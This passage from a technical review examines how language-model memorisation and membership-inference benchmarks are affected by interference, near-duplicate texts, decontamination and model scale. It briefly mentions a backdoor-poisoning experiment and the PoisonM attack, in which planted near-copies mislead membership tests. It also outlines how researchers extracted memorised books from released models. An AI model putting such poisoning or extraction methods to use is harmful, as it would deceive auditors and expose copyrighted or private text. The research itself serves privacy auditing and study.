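The term $1/\sqrt{n}$ is ordinary sampling error, and the other two account for the combined influence of many texts. With 5,600 test texts, about as many as in a typical Hubble set, the sampling term is 0.013. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001, its term adds 0.0075. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, it adds 0.075, which is much larger than the sampling term. Each text's influence on the others must therefore shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ as $n$ grows.

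This is plausible for a large corpus, where one text among $N$ often has an influence of about $1/N$. Mathematicians have proved such limits for some simple models, and for neural networks under stronger assumptions, including early stopping. The value of $\beta$ is also small if a model fits its training data almost perfectly, because the loss on every training text then stays near zero. Language models that see most texts once are far from a perfect fit, so their stability would have to come from the weak influence of each text.

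Hubble may not meet these conditions. Swapping one text can mean swapping 256 copies, which have more influence than a single copy. Also, because $\beta$ limits the largest effect on any training text, a few closely related texts, such as the ELLie items that share a sentence, could make $\beta$ large. A benchmark that fails the conditions may still give good estimates, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

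Even and colleagues compared the many-run and one-run designs only on synthetic data, using linear regression. The attack had an AUC of 0.561 in both designs. With a training method that adds noise to protect privacy, the AUCs were 0.504 and 0.503. Interference was negligible, but they had chosen models that satisfy the theorem's stability conditions. The experiment supports the theorem but does not show that language models meet those conditions.

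### Privacy audits with one training run

Even and colleagues credit the one-run design to Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, who introduced it in 2023 to audit differential privacy. A training algorithm has this property if adding or removing any one record changes the probabilities of its possible results only within a set limit. Two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, define the limit, and they also restrict every membership inference attack:

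$$\text{TPR} \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

In the synthetic experiment with added noise, $\varepsilon$ was 0.602 and $\delta$ was 0.01. At a false positive rate of 1%, no attack on an algorithm with these values can identify more than 2.8% of members on average. An auditor can include many records at random, train once and attack the model. If the share of members identified exceeds the limit by more than chance can explain, the algorithm does not provide the privacy its developers claim.

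Interference does less harm to such an audit than to a benchmark. The limit applies to each record whatever else is in the training data, so interference should not make a sound algorithm look faulty. But it can hide leakage, and according to Even and colleagues, later studies trace the main limitation of one-run audits to it. This is acceptable to an auditor who only wants to prove a minimum amount of leakage, but not to a researcher who wants to know the size of an effect.

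Confounding can make a sound algorithm look faulty. When Even and colleagues drew the non-members from a different distribution than the members, the uncorrected results exceeded the theoretical limit, although the algorithm satisfied it.

### Hubble's single-domain models

Wei and colleagues checked whether inserted texts from their three domains affect one another by using the three one-billion-parameter models that were each trained with inserted texts from only one domain. Each model performed about as well on its own domain's tests as the ordinary perturbed model, which was trained with texts from all three. Repeating a test question many times therefore doesn't seem to affect how well the model memorises a book passage.

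This is good evidence that average results for one domain do not depend much on the other domains, at least at this model size. No such check exists for the eight-billion-parameter models, which memorise more from the same number of copies. The check also can't detect interference within a domain, because the privacy-only model trained on the same biographies as the ordinary perturbed model.

Interference occurs within a domain. The perturbed models assign higher probabilities to the held-out biographies than the standard models do, although neither trained on them. If the biographies follow Hubble's usual proportions, a perturbed model trained on about 51,000 copies of 2,800 other biographies. From these it could learn the order of the sentences, the format of the identifiers and the usual form of an email address.

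Interference can also make a model worse on held-out texts. In the WinoGrande results, for example, training on one question of a pair lowered accuracy on its partner.

### Two estimates of memorisation

Hubble allows two estimates of how much training on a text lowered its loss. The within-model estimate compares inserted and held-out texts in the perturbed model. The between-model estimate compares the standard and perturbed models on the same inserted texts. The invented losses below show how much the two estimates can differ.

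| Average loss | Standard model | Perturbed model | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted biographies | 2.52 | 1.60 | 0.92 |
| Held-out biographies | 2.50 | 2.10 | 0.40 |

The within-model estimate is 2.10 − 1.60 = 0.50. The between-model estimate is 2.52 − 1.60 = 0.92, nearly twice as large.

Most of the gap comes from the template. The perturbed model's loss on biographies outside its training data is 0.40 lower than the standard model's, and the inserted biographies presumably benefit by about the same amount. The between-model estimate includes this benefit, while the within-model estimate excludes it because it applies to both groups of biographies.

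The within-model estimate is instead distorted by a chance difference in difficulty. Judging by the standard model's losses, the inserted biographies happen to be harder by 0.02, which makes the effect of training look smaller than it is. Subtracting the fall in loss on held-out texts from the fall on inserted texts removes both the template's effect and the difference in difficulty, giving 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52. This assumes that the template would have helped both groups equally, which random assignment makes true on average.

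If $L$ is the loss on a text, the same calculation splits the total effect into two parts:

$$\underbrace{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{all}}}_{0.92} \;=\; \underbrace{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{others}}}_{0.40} \;+\; \underbrace{L_{\text{others}} - L_{\text{all}}}_{0.52}$$

The subscripts show whether the model trained on none of the inserted biographies, all except this one, or all of them. The total of 0.92 is relevant to a developer deciding whether to remove the whole collection, but a person who wants to know the effect of removing only their own biography needs the 0.52.

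The between-model estimate also includes random variation between training runs. If the perturbed model were better at all biographies by 0.03 for reasons unrelated to the insertions, the between-model estimate would rise to 0.95 and the apparent template effect to 0.43, but the within-model estimate would stay at 0.50 and the combined one at 0.52. With one run per condition, Wei and colleagues can't separate a small template effect from this random variation.

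The single-domain models could help estimate the variation between runs. Three of the one-billion-parameter models of the usual depth were trained on 100 billion tokens without any of the biographies: the standard, copyright-only and test-question-only models. The spread of their losses on the biographies would roughly estimate this variation, though the estimate might be too low because the three models share nearly all their training data.

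### Ten experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk went much further in sharing one model between experiments. They argue that a language model learns many tasks at once, so researchers should be able to intervene on several in the same training run. Their ten experiments changed 3.7 billion of the 210 billion training tokens, or 1.8%.

| Experiment | Tokens changed | Change to the training |
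|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 26 million | Texts about fictional entities, with the number adjusted every 1,000 steps to the model's progress |
| Mathematics | 180 million | Synthetic school problems with worked solutions |
| Contamination | 106 million | Test questions with their answers |
| Canaries | 246 million | Conversations, most of them ending in a secret string |
| Verbatim completion | 1.1 billion | Other ordinary text in place of sequences containing any of 1,000 chosen passages |
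| Watermarks | 210 million | Random noise in the numbers representing the tokens |
| Poisoning | 235 million | Two backdoors |
| Forgetting | 19 million | Other ordinary text in place of whole batches |
| News | 152 million | Articles for later research on unlearning |
| Replacement | 1.5 billion | Other ordinary text, for an experiment by a separate research group |

About 2.6 billion of the changed tokens were ordinary text from the same source as the rest of the corpus. The more unusual material made up roughly 0.5% of the training data, which is still several times Hubble's share.

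The comparison model was the original OLMo 2, which started from the same random parameters and trained on the same batches apart from the changes. This removes two major sources of variation between runs. The final losses on new text were almost identical, at 2.6088 for the original and 2.6100 for the model with the experiments. On 10,000 held-out test questions, the original scored 55.5% and the model with the experiments scored 55.2%.

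Similar overall performance doesn't rule out interference between particular experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore developed a cheaper test that continues the training of an existing model:

1. Take a checkpoint of the original model, saved after 210 billion tokens.
2. Train it for 100 more steps, with one experiment's material replacing about 1% of the data.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not just the one whose material was added.
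4. Repeat this from the same checkpoint for each experiment, and then for all of them together.

To check that the method could find interference, they first applied it to ten standard sets of test questions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They then tested nine of their ten experiments and found no significant effect of any experiment on another's outcome. Training on the mathematics problems, for example, raised accuracy on easy mathematics problems by 45 points but left the other outcomes within their normal range. They also found no significant interference in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

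The joint run also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies that had used separate runs. This is encouraging, but it is a weaker check than the dependence test, because a finding such as "more copies cause more contamination" could still hold despite considerable interference, even if the size of the effect changed.

### What the dependence test can miss

The test can't detect effects smaller than the normal fluctuation of each outcome. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured this fluctuation over 2,000 steps of ordinary training and counted only larger changes as significant. In the larger models, accuracy on the mathematics problems moved by about a percentage point without any intervention, so interference of that size would have gone unnoticed.

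A 100-step test could also miss interactions that build up slowly over a run of 100,000 steps. The test covered only nine experiments. It excluded the verbatim-completion experiment because the checkpoint had already trained on the passages removed for it, so leaving them out for another 100 steps would have had almost no effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that the same problem may apply to other kinds of memorisation, because which texts a model memorises can depend on everything else in the corpus.

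The test could also miss an interaction among three experiments, because it adds the experiments only one at a time and then all together. In the combined run, other interactions could cancel that one out.

The test compares whole experiments by their average outcomes, so it can miss effects between texts in the same experiment. This is its most important gap for an insertion benchmark. If Hubble's biographies were one of the experiments, the test could correctly show that they have no effect on book passages and still not detect their effect on one another.

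Researchers could test whether the effect of a person's own biography changes with the number of similar ones by training a model on half of Hubble's roughly 2,800 inserted biographies. Hubble already has models trained on all of them and on none.

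## Near-duplicates and the question of what counts as a member

Wei and colleagues found a severe case of interference in ELLie, their test of what a sentence leaves unsaid. The standard models answered almost none of the questions correctly, while the perturbed models answered more than 50% correctly, even on items that did not appear in the training data.

Many ELLie items share a first sentence and differ only in the second, which is a question about the first. For example, several items might begin "The waiter cut the bread with a knife, and the cook did too", followed by a question about what the cook cut in one item and what the cook used in another. These items passed the check for duplicates because their full texts differ, so the random draw could give them different copy levels. If one item has 16 copies and the other has 0, the model has still trained 16 times on the sentence that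 answers the other item's question.

Some of the improvement may come from learning the form of the answers, since the models had to generate them exactly. Either way, the held-out items were not clean non-members, and Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie could not be used to study dilution.

### Assigning related texts together

ELLie needed the same care as the WinoGrande pairs, from which Wei and colleagues inserted at most one question each. Experimenters should look for related texts within the pool before they draw copy levels, and then draw a level for each family of texts rather than for each text. They can do this in two ways:

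- Give every text in a family the same copy level. This keeps all the texts, but the shared wording appears more often than the level indicates. Four items at level 16 put their common sentence into the training data 64 times.
- Keep one text from each family and discard the others. This makes the pool smaller, but the copy counts are true.

Keeping one text is better for measuring the effect of repetition, and it costs less precision than the number of discarded texts suggests. If each family has $m$ texts and the scores within a family have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ texts assigned by family are worth only about

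$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent texts. With 1,000 items in families of four and a correlation of 0.5, that is 400. Keeping one item per family leaves 250.

### The exact text and its family

Near-copies cause the same problem outside benchmarks. Two newspapers may print the same agency story with different headlines and a few cuts. If the training data includes only one version, an attack may still flag the other as a member.

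Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, separate the two possibilities with what they call a four-world audit. They train models under all four combinations of whether the training data contains the exact text and whether it contains any near-copies.

| | No near-copy in training | Near-copy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text absent | $H_{00}$ | $H_{01}$ |
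| Exact text present | $H_{10}$ | $H_{11}$ |

A standard test compares $H_{10}$ with $H_{00}$, and researchers set the attack's threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of texts in $H_{00}$. But a text is also a non-member in $H_{01}$, and the threshold puts no limit on how many texts the attack flags there. Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case false positive rate is the larger of the two rates, $P_{00}$ and $P_{01}$, and can be as high as 100%. The proof requires no assumption about the attack or about how similar the near-copies are. If a share $q$ of the absent texts have a near-copy in the training data, the rate in practice is

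$$\text{FPR} = (1-q)\,P_{00} + q\,P_{01}$$

Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles that the model never trained on, and 1,000 of them have near-copies in the training data. If the attack flags 1% of the articles without near-copies and 99.7% of those with them, it flags 90 + 997 = 1,087 articles, when the publisher expected about 100. Even if only 1% of the articles had near-copies, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to 2%.

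The same framework explains what went wrong with ELLie. Wei and colleagues wanted to compare $H_{10}$ with $H_{00}$, but most families had some items in the training data. Comparing inserted and held-out items was therefore closer to comparing $H_{11}$ with $H_{01}$, which measures what an item adds when the model is already trained on others from its family.

### False positives on news stories and Wikipedia

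The 99.7% in the example is a measured rate. Liu and colleagues took 200 passages with natural near-copies from CC-News, a collection of web news articles, and 100 control passages without any. They measured the similarity of two texts as the number of distinct five-token sequences that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. Two 100-token texts that differ in one token near the middle share 91 such sequences out of 101, a similarity of 0.90. For nearly all of the 200 passages, the closest near-copy had a similarity of at least 0.5.

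Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, 64 with the near-copies and 64 without. For each model, they randomly chose which of the exact passages to include. Their main attack was LiRA, with a separate threshold for each passage. They set these thresholds using only the models trained without the near-copies, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. On the models trained with the near-copies, the attack wrongly flagged 99.7% of the absent passages as members.

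With one threshold for all passages, the rate was 61%. This is still far too high, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the result depends on the attack. In the controls, which provide the fairest comparison, a loss attack with a single threshold and a nominal rate of 5% flagged 88% of absent passages with near-copies and 1.2% of those without. The threshold therefore worked properly except when near-copies were present.

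A smaller test on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gave a similar result. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 96 copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and tested 56 passages with natural near-copies and 32 controls without them. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, near-copies raised the share of absent passages flagged as members from 1.4% to 81%. The share for the controls was 1.9%.

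Liu and colleagues replaced the CC-News near-copies with paraphrases to test whether shared wording or shared meaning led the attack to flag absent passages. A language model rewrote each passage while preserving its facts, and they kept the eight versions that overlapped least with the original, with an average similarity of 0.01. The attack then flagged 10% of the absent passages at a nominal 5%, compared with 88% for the natural near-copies, so shared wording was the main cause. Meaning mattered more in a separate experiment with news summaries, where the models trained for several passes and paraphrases alone were detectable with an AUC of 0.89.

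These are all fine-tuned models, which retain much stronger traces of a text than pretrained ones do. In them, a single exposure to a passage without near-copies allowed almost perfect detection when the attack tested each passage separately. In Hubble's largest pretrained model, the loss attack had an AUC of only 0.54 on passages with one copy. A single near-copy in pretraining would therefore push far fewer texts over the threshold, although a widely reprinted story may have hundreds of near-copies. The formula also applies to pretraining, but the 99.7% figure should not be carried over.

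### Recovering evidence about the exact text

Near-copies don't erase all evidence about the exact text. The table gives the AUCs for the loss attack on CC-News.

| Comparison | What it detects | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| $H_{10}$ against $H_{00}$ | The exact text, with no near-copies | 0.87 |
| $H_{01}$ against $H_{00}$ | The near-copies, without the exact text | 0.98 |
| $H_{11}$ against $H_{01}$ | The exact text, with near-copies already present | 0.75 |

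The near-copies are probably easier to detect than the exact text because a family can contribute several of them, while the exact text appears once. The AUC of 0.75 shows that the exact text still has a detectable effect of its own. An attacker who knows the whole family can use this effect by training the reference models on the near-copies too. With this approach, LiRA identified 64% of members on CC-News at a false positive rate of about 2%.

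An outsider rarely knows every near-copy of a passage. In a test with eight near-copies per passage, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker only some of them and aimed for a false positive rate of 5%. The actual rate was 70% with one known near-copy, 19% with two and 6% with four. For a story that hundreds of websites have reprinted, finding half of the versions would be very difficult.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem either. When they raised it until only 5% of absent passages with near-copies were flagged, the share of members detected when no near-copies were present fell from 34% to zero. They recommend that an auditor who can't rule out near-copies should report only that the model was exposed to the family, and rely on training records or access logs to show that the exact text was used.

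### How much a near-copy counts

Whether near-copies matter in a benchmark depends on how much each one contributes compared with an exact copy. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, extend their earlier work on altered copyright traps to measure this:

1. Generate canaries of 100 tokens, and make several altered versions of each.
2. Flip a coin for each canary. If it comes up heads, add the canary and its altered versions to the training data. Otherwise add none of them.
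3. Continue training an existing model on the data, and measure the AUC of an attack on the original canaries.
4. Repeat the training with exact copies only, and find the number of exact copies that produces the same AUC.

If nine altered versions raise the AUC as much as six exact copies, each altered version is worth about two-thirds of an exact copy. In four small models from different developers, a version with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was worth at least 0.6 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced was worth between 0.13 and 0.19.

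The models could also connect pieces that were no longer adjacent. When Shilov and colleagues cut a canary into 20-token pieces and put a random token between them, each altered version contributed 0.83 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. The figure fell to 0.70 with ten random tokens between the pieces, and to 0.48 with the pieces scattered separately through the training data. Choosing replacement words that preserved the meaning added little, which agrees with the result for the CC-News paraphrases.

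Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public web corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 near-copies that differed by no more than 10 edits per 100 tokens. If each counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, those near-copies would add the equivalent of 1,800 copies. This assumes that the contributions still add up at such high counts, which the canary experiments did not test. Even so, exact counts from a public corpus, such as those Nik Khah used for sentences from novels, can badly understate how often a model saw nearly the same words.

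### Non-members made of familiar pieces

Even an ordinary non-member may consist largely of word sequences that occur in the training data. Duan and colleagues calculated the share of seven-word sequences in the Pile's non-members that also appear in its training portion. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 39.3% for arXiv papers and 76.9% for GitHub code. A 200-word Wikipedia extract contains 194 seven-word sequences, so at that average rate about 63 of them would be in the training data.

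The sequences may come from many documents, so a high share does not mean any one document is a near-copy. But a high share does make the boundary between members and non-members less clear than the labels suggest.

Duan and colleagues also report a result that seems to conflict with the CC-News test. When they changed a small fraction of the tokens in members, the attacks confidently classified the altered texts as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. The likely reason is that a substituted word is usually harder to predict than the original, which raises the loss. Pythia memorises most texts only weakly, so a few odd words can easily raise the loss by more than training lowered it. The CC-News test had no such penalty because its passages were natural text and LiRA compared each one only with itself across models.

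A model can reproduce some unseen texts word for word. One of Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments replicated *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. After they removed every training sequence that contained one of their 1,000 chosen passages, the model still completed 74.4% of the sequences it had never seen verbatim.

One likely explanation is that near-copies survived the removal. Another is that some passages follow a predictable pattern, such as a numbered list. The rate would almost certainly be much lower for arbitrary prose. Still, the result means that verbatim output alone does not prove that the exact text was in the training data.

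### Reworded biographies and test questions

Wei and colleagues trained Hubble's two paraphrase models, with one and eight billion parameters, to test what happens when a model sees the content of a text but never its original wording. They reworded every copy differently, so a biography assigned 256 copies became 256 different texts.

The biographical facts remained easy to extract. When the attacker knew all but one detail and used the model to pick it from a list, the larger model trained on paraphrases was right 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. The smaller model trained on paraphrases did not generate the details when given only a name, so this kind of leak depends on model size and the form of the attack.

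On the original MMLU questions, by contrast, both paraphrase models stayed at chance (25%). The corresponding standard models also scored near chance (25% and 28% in a separate evaluation), so the reworded questions mainly failed to raise the score rather than damaging an existing skill.

A plausible explanation is that every version of Dora Sloan's biography still contains her name and the exact name of her college. Rewording changes the sentences around these strings but preserves the link between them. An MMLU question often has no such distinctive name, and the model must answer with only the letter of an option. If the model has linked that letter to one wording of the question, the link may not carry over to another wording.

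### Exact or family-level membership

Under a strict definition, Dora's original biography is not a member of the paraphrase model's training data, but the model still reveals where she studied. A broad definition that counts paraphrases would make the original MMLU questions members, even though training on the paraphrases did not help the model answer the originals. Neither definition predicts the practical consequence in both cases, which supports the argument in the slides for *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that the definition should match the consequences that matter.

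For a novelist who wants to know whether a model trained on a book, it usually makes no difference whether the copy was the publisher's edition or a bad scan, so family-level membership is the right standard. If a newspaper claims that a developer copied a story from its website, and fifty other sites carried the same story, that standard is wrong because it does not identify which site the copy came from. A licensing dispute may also depend on which copy the developer used. A private person is mainly concerned with whether the model reveals the facts, however the source worded them.

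Family-level membership is harder to define because someone has to decide how similar two texts must be. Developers' contamination checks differ on this. OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when checking GPT-4, while Meta looked for shared sequences of eight tokens when checking Llama 3. A loose rule would count stock phrases as evidence of copying, but a strict one would miss a lightly edited article. Exact membership avoids this choice, which is a good reason to use it for counting copies in an experiment.

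Extending membership to texts that are close in meaning also doesn't prevent deliberate manipulation, according to Liu and colleagues. They cite a 2025 paper by Mangaokar and colleagues, *What Really is a Member?*, which introduced an attack called PoisonM. In this attack, someone who can add carefully chosen texts to the training data can mislead membership inference about other texts. For example, planted near-copies can make an absent text look like a member.

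### How far decontamination helps

Hubble's decontamination searched only for exact matches, so a web page with as few as two words changed in a long passage could remain in the training data. By Shilov and colleagues' measure, such a page would probably contribute most of what an exact copy contributes to memorisation.

Hidden near-copies probably do little harm to comparisons within Hubble. No web page contains the fictional biographies, and passages from rarely downloaded books are unlikely to have many near-copies. Random assignment also spreads any near-copies that do exist evenly across the copy levels. If every passage had one hidden near-copy that counted as 0.6 of an exact copy, texts at level 1 would in effect have 1.6 copies and held-out texts 0.6. The comparison would still be fair, but the labels would be wrong, and the effect of going from 0.6 to 1.6 copies may differ from the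 effect of going from 0 to 1.

Searching the web corpus could not have prevented the ELLie problem, because the related texts were all in the experimenters' own pool.

Decontamination helps less when someone uses an attack on an ordinary model. Liu and colleagues removed every CC-News near-copy with a similarity of 0.8 or more, a common threshold for cleaning training data, and fine-tuned the models again. At a nominal rate of 5%, the attack still flagged 92% of absent passages whose closest near-copy had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, and 99% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. It also flagged about two-thirds or more of the passages whose closest near-copies had been removed, because less similar versions remained.

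## Whether the results carry over to other models

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as Hubble's largest models saw, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as they have. Authors, patients and test-makers mostly want to know about models like these, or the chat assistants that companies build on them. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave an early reason for caution about applying results from one model to another. It found that memorisation grew steadily with model size, prompt length and the number of copies of a text in the training data, but that the pattern was more complicated across model families.

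The table lists the main differences and how each could bias Hubble's results as estimates for a large commercial model.

| Hubble | Large commercial models | Likely bias in Hubble's results |
|---|---|---|
| At most 8 billion parameters | Often 70 billion or more | Too low, because larger models memorise more |
| At most 500 billion tokens | 15 trillion or more | Too high for the same number of copies, because of dilution |
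| Exact copies | Exact and altered copies | Too high per copy, but too low for a text with altered copies that nobody counted |
| Copies spread evenly over training | Some sources only in one stage | Too low for late sources, too high for early ones |
| Short texts, kept whole between markers | Long documents cut into many pieces | Probably too high for a passage deep inside a book |
| English | Many languages | Unknown |
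| No instruction tuning | Further training as a chat assistant | Too high for what a user would see |

Hubble's largest model was trained on about 62 tokens per parameter, Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 and Llama 3 70B on about 210. Llama 3 8B therefore probably memorised a text with 16 copies in its training data less strongly than a Hubble model of the same size did. For the 70B model, the extra parameters should increase memorisation and the extra data should reduce it, and Hubble's two model sizes are too few to show which effect is larger.

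### Where a passage begins

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, inserted much longer texts than Hubble's. Their passages from Project Gutenberg books have 8,192 tokens each, over 80 times Hubble's average. Each passage exactly fills the context window, which is the stretch of text that a model can process at once, so every copy begins at the first position. They used two main designs:

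- In the dense design, a model trains on 10,000 passages and nothing else, for up to 80 passes. The number of passes is also the number of copies.
- In the sparse design, passages make up 2% of 83 billion training tokens, and the rest is educational web text. The passages are in groups of 500, and each group has a fixed number of copies between 1 and 128.

In the sparse design, the one-billion-parameter model began to reproduce passages substantially at about 64 copies, the three-billion model at 32 and the eight-billion model at 16. At 128 copies, the largest model could use a 50-token prompt to continue 248 of the 500 passages for 8,000 tokens without an error.

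Those prompts all began at the first token of a passage. When prompts began 64 or 128 tokens later, reproduction fell sharply. Longer prompts helped but never restored it fully. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models use the earliest tokens in the window as a cue for retrieving the rest. The cue seems to be the opening words rather than the start-of-document marker, because hiding the marker from the smallest model made almost no difference to prompts that began at the first token.

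They then moved the repeated text away from the start by replacing the first 4,000 tokens of each copy with an unrelated excerpt. The table compares the two placements for the eight-billion-parameter model, with prompts taken from the start of the repeated text. The ROUGE-L score, which gives partial credit for words in the same order, is about 0.18 for unrelated passages.

| Copies | ROUGE-L, text at the start | Loss | ROUGE-L, text 4,000 tokens in | Loss |
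|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 2.78 | 0.176 | 4.41 |
| 8 | 0.191 | 1.23 | 0.179 | 2.55 |
| 64 | 0.888 | 0.02 | 0.184 | 1.30 |
| 128 | 0.965 | 0.01 | 0.181 | 1.29 |

Xu and colleagues recommend this placement to prevent memorisation. It prevented verbatim reproduction, at least when the model always chose the most likely token. But the loss on the moved text fell from 4.41 to 1.29 as the number of copies rose, a drop that a membership inference attack would probably detect easily.

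Hubble resembles the second placement in that copies of a passage begin at different positions and follow different text, because Wei and colleagues spliced each copy into a random gap. Hubble's models still reproduce passages that were inserted many times, so a passage doesn't have to appear at the start of the window every time to be memorised. The results may differ because Hubble puts an end-of-text marker before each copy, whereas Xu and colleagues put nothing between the unrelated excerpt and the repeated text, or because Hubble's texts are far shorter. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

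Hubble's reproduction test may be too favourable to the attacker, because its prompts always begin with the first token of the inserted passage. Anyone could check this on the released models by starting the prompts 50 tokens into each passage. The released training records also show where each copy was placed, so researchers could test whether the models memorised copies near the start of a training sequence more strongly. Texts inserted once would give the cleanest comparison, but the models memorise them so weakly that texts inserted four times may be more useful.

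### Inserted books in the Apertus models

The nearest test at production scale comes from Apertus, a pair of open models from a Swiss project led by EPFL and ETH Zurich. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the data is not in English.

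They inserted Gutenberg passages using Xu and colleagues' grouping method, with 1 to 128 copies per passage and one group held out. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they added a set with 500 passages per group to the first 9 trillion training tokens and a set with 167 new passages per group to the next 3 trillion. The copies total about 2.4 billion tokens, or 0.016% of the training data, the same share as in Hubble's larger corpus.

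Neither model reproduced the passages more than it would by chance. When the larger model was given 500 tokens of a passage, the next 500 tokens it generated had an average ROUGE-L of 0.178 for held-out passages and 0.188 for passages with 128 copies in the training data. Prompts of up to 5,000 tokens did no better.

This is weak evidence about ordinary models, because the developers used Goldfish loss, a training method designed to prevent reproduction. It leaves about one token in 50 out of the loss calculation, so the model never learns to predict that token from that context. A formula applied to the preceding 50 tokens determines whether a token is left out, so every exact copy has the same gaps. When Xu and colleagues tried Goldfish loss in their sparse design, the eight-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-L stayed below 0.4 at 128 copies. With ordinary training it was above 0.95 for most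 passages.

Goldfish loss alone therefore explains much of the Apertus result. The remaining drop, from somewhat under 0.4 to 0.18, could come from dilution in a corpus 180 times as large, or from forgetting during the last 3 trillion tokens, which contained no inserted texts. The two projects also used different architectures and data, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

The Apertus test also measured only the text the models generated. That text suggests that the inserted passages had some effect. When the larger model always chose its most likely token, it tended to repeat itself, but less so for passages with 128 copies in the training data. It produced about 157 different tokens in 500 for those passages, compared with about 115 for held-out passages. Measuring the loss on the inserted and held-out passages would be a much more sensitive test.

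Of 10,672 passages, 22 came out nearly verbatim, with a ROUGE-L of 0.7 or more, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These works also occur throughout the web data, so their true copy counts were far higher than labelled. The web versions have different line breaks, which change the 50 preceding tokens and therefore which tokens are left out. A token left out of one version can be included in another, so the model eventually learns them all.

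Among the most strongly memorised 5% of passages, those from the first set had higher scores than those from the second. This seems to contradict Hubble's finding that memorisation of early texts fades. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that the two sets may differ in difficulty. The model may also have seen fewer copies of the second set than intended, because the data prepared for that stage came to about 9.3 trillion tokens and the model trained on only 3 trillion. If the software drew on every source in proportion, about two-thirds of the second set's copies were never used. Well-known works with extra copies on the web may also dominate the top 5%, so the result is a poor test of how timing affects memorisation.

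Apertus illustrates why spreading copies evenly through training is unrealistic. Its developers changed the mixture of sources in stages and added a cleaned version of Wikipedia only in the last 1.5 trillion tokens. If late copies are memorised most strongly, as in Hubble's timing runs, a benchmark with evenly spaced copies would underestimate how well such a model has memorised that version of Wikipedia.

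Xu and colleagues suggest that an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model might memorise a passage after only two or three exposures. Extending the trend in their three thresholds gives about four. Both figures are for a corpus of 83 billion tokens, which is far too small for a model of that size, so neither is a useful forecast for a commercial model.

### Extracting whole books from released models

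Other researchers have tested large models directly by trying to extract books that the models probably trained on. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection known to be in several models' training data. They took 100 tokens from the start of each book, moved forward ten characters, took another 100, and continued to the end. This gives about 27,000 overlapping extracts for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted an extract as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of continuing the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token.

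Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It wrote out a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book when given the first few words.

No insertion benchmark could have shown this, since Hubble's longest texts are far shorter than a chapter. The result also limits how much the prompt's starting position can matter, because the model could continue from nearly anywhere in the most heavily memorised books, even though the prompts began at arbitrary points. However, testing a start every ten characters gives the attacker many chances to find a favourable one.

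These studies lack a count of the copies. Nobody outside Meta knows how many times *Harry Potter* appeared in Llama 3.1's training data, in full or in quotations, so the result can't show how many copies it takes to memorise a book. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, used popularity as a substitute. They gave a version of Llama 3.1 70B passages of 500 tokens from 32 Gutenberg books and compared the next 30 tokens it produced with the original. Books with more Goodreads ratings tended to score higher (correlation 0.5). Five control books, added to Project Gutenberg after the model's cutoff, had low scores.

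A popular book has more copies online, but it also has more reviews, summaries and quotations. Hubble helps to separate the effect of the copies from the effect of these other texts. When Wei and colleagues gave popular and unpopular books the same numbers of copies, the models memorised them about equally well. The correlation that Ma and colleagues found is therefore probably due mostly to the number of copies. This assumes that what holds for an eight-billion-parameter model also holds for one nine times as large.

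### A scaling law for membership inference

For membership inference, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, offer a formula that covers models of any size. They first trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that a model can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. They then trained models on web text without duplicates and measured how well the loss attack worked. Their score is F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are members with the share of members that the attack flags. In their tests, random guessing gives 0.5. The formula is

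$$F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c_1\,\sigma\!\left(c_2\left(\frac{|D|}{C} + c_3\right)\right)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

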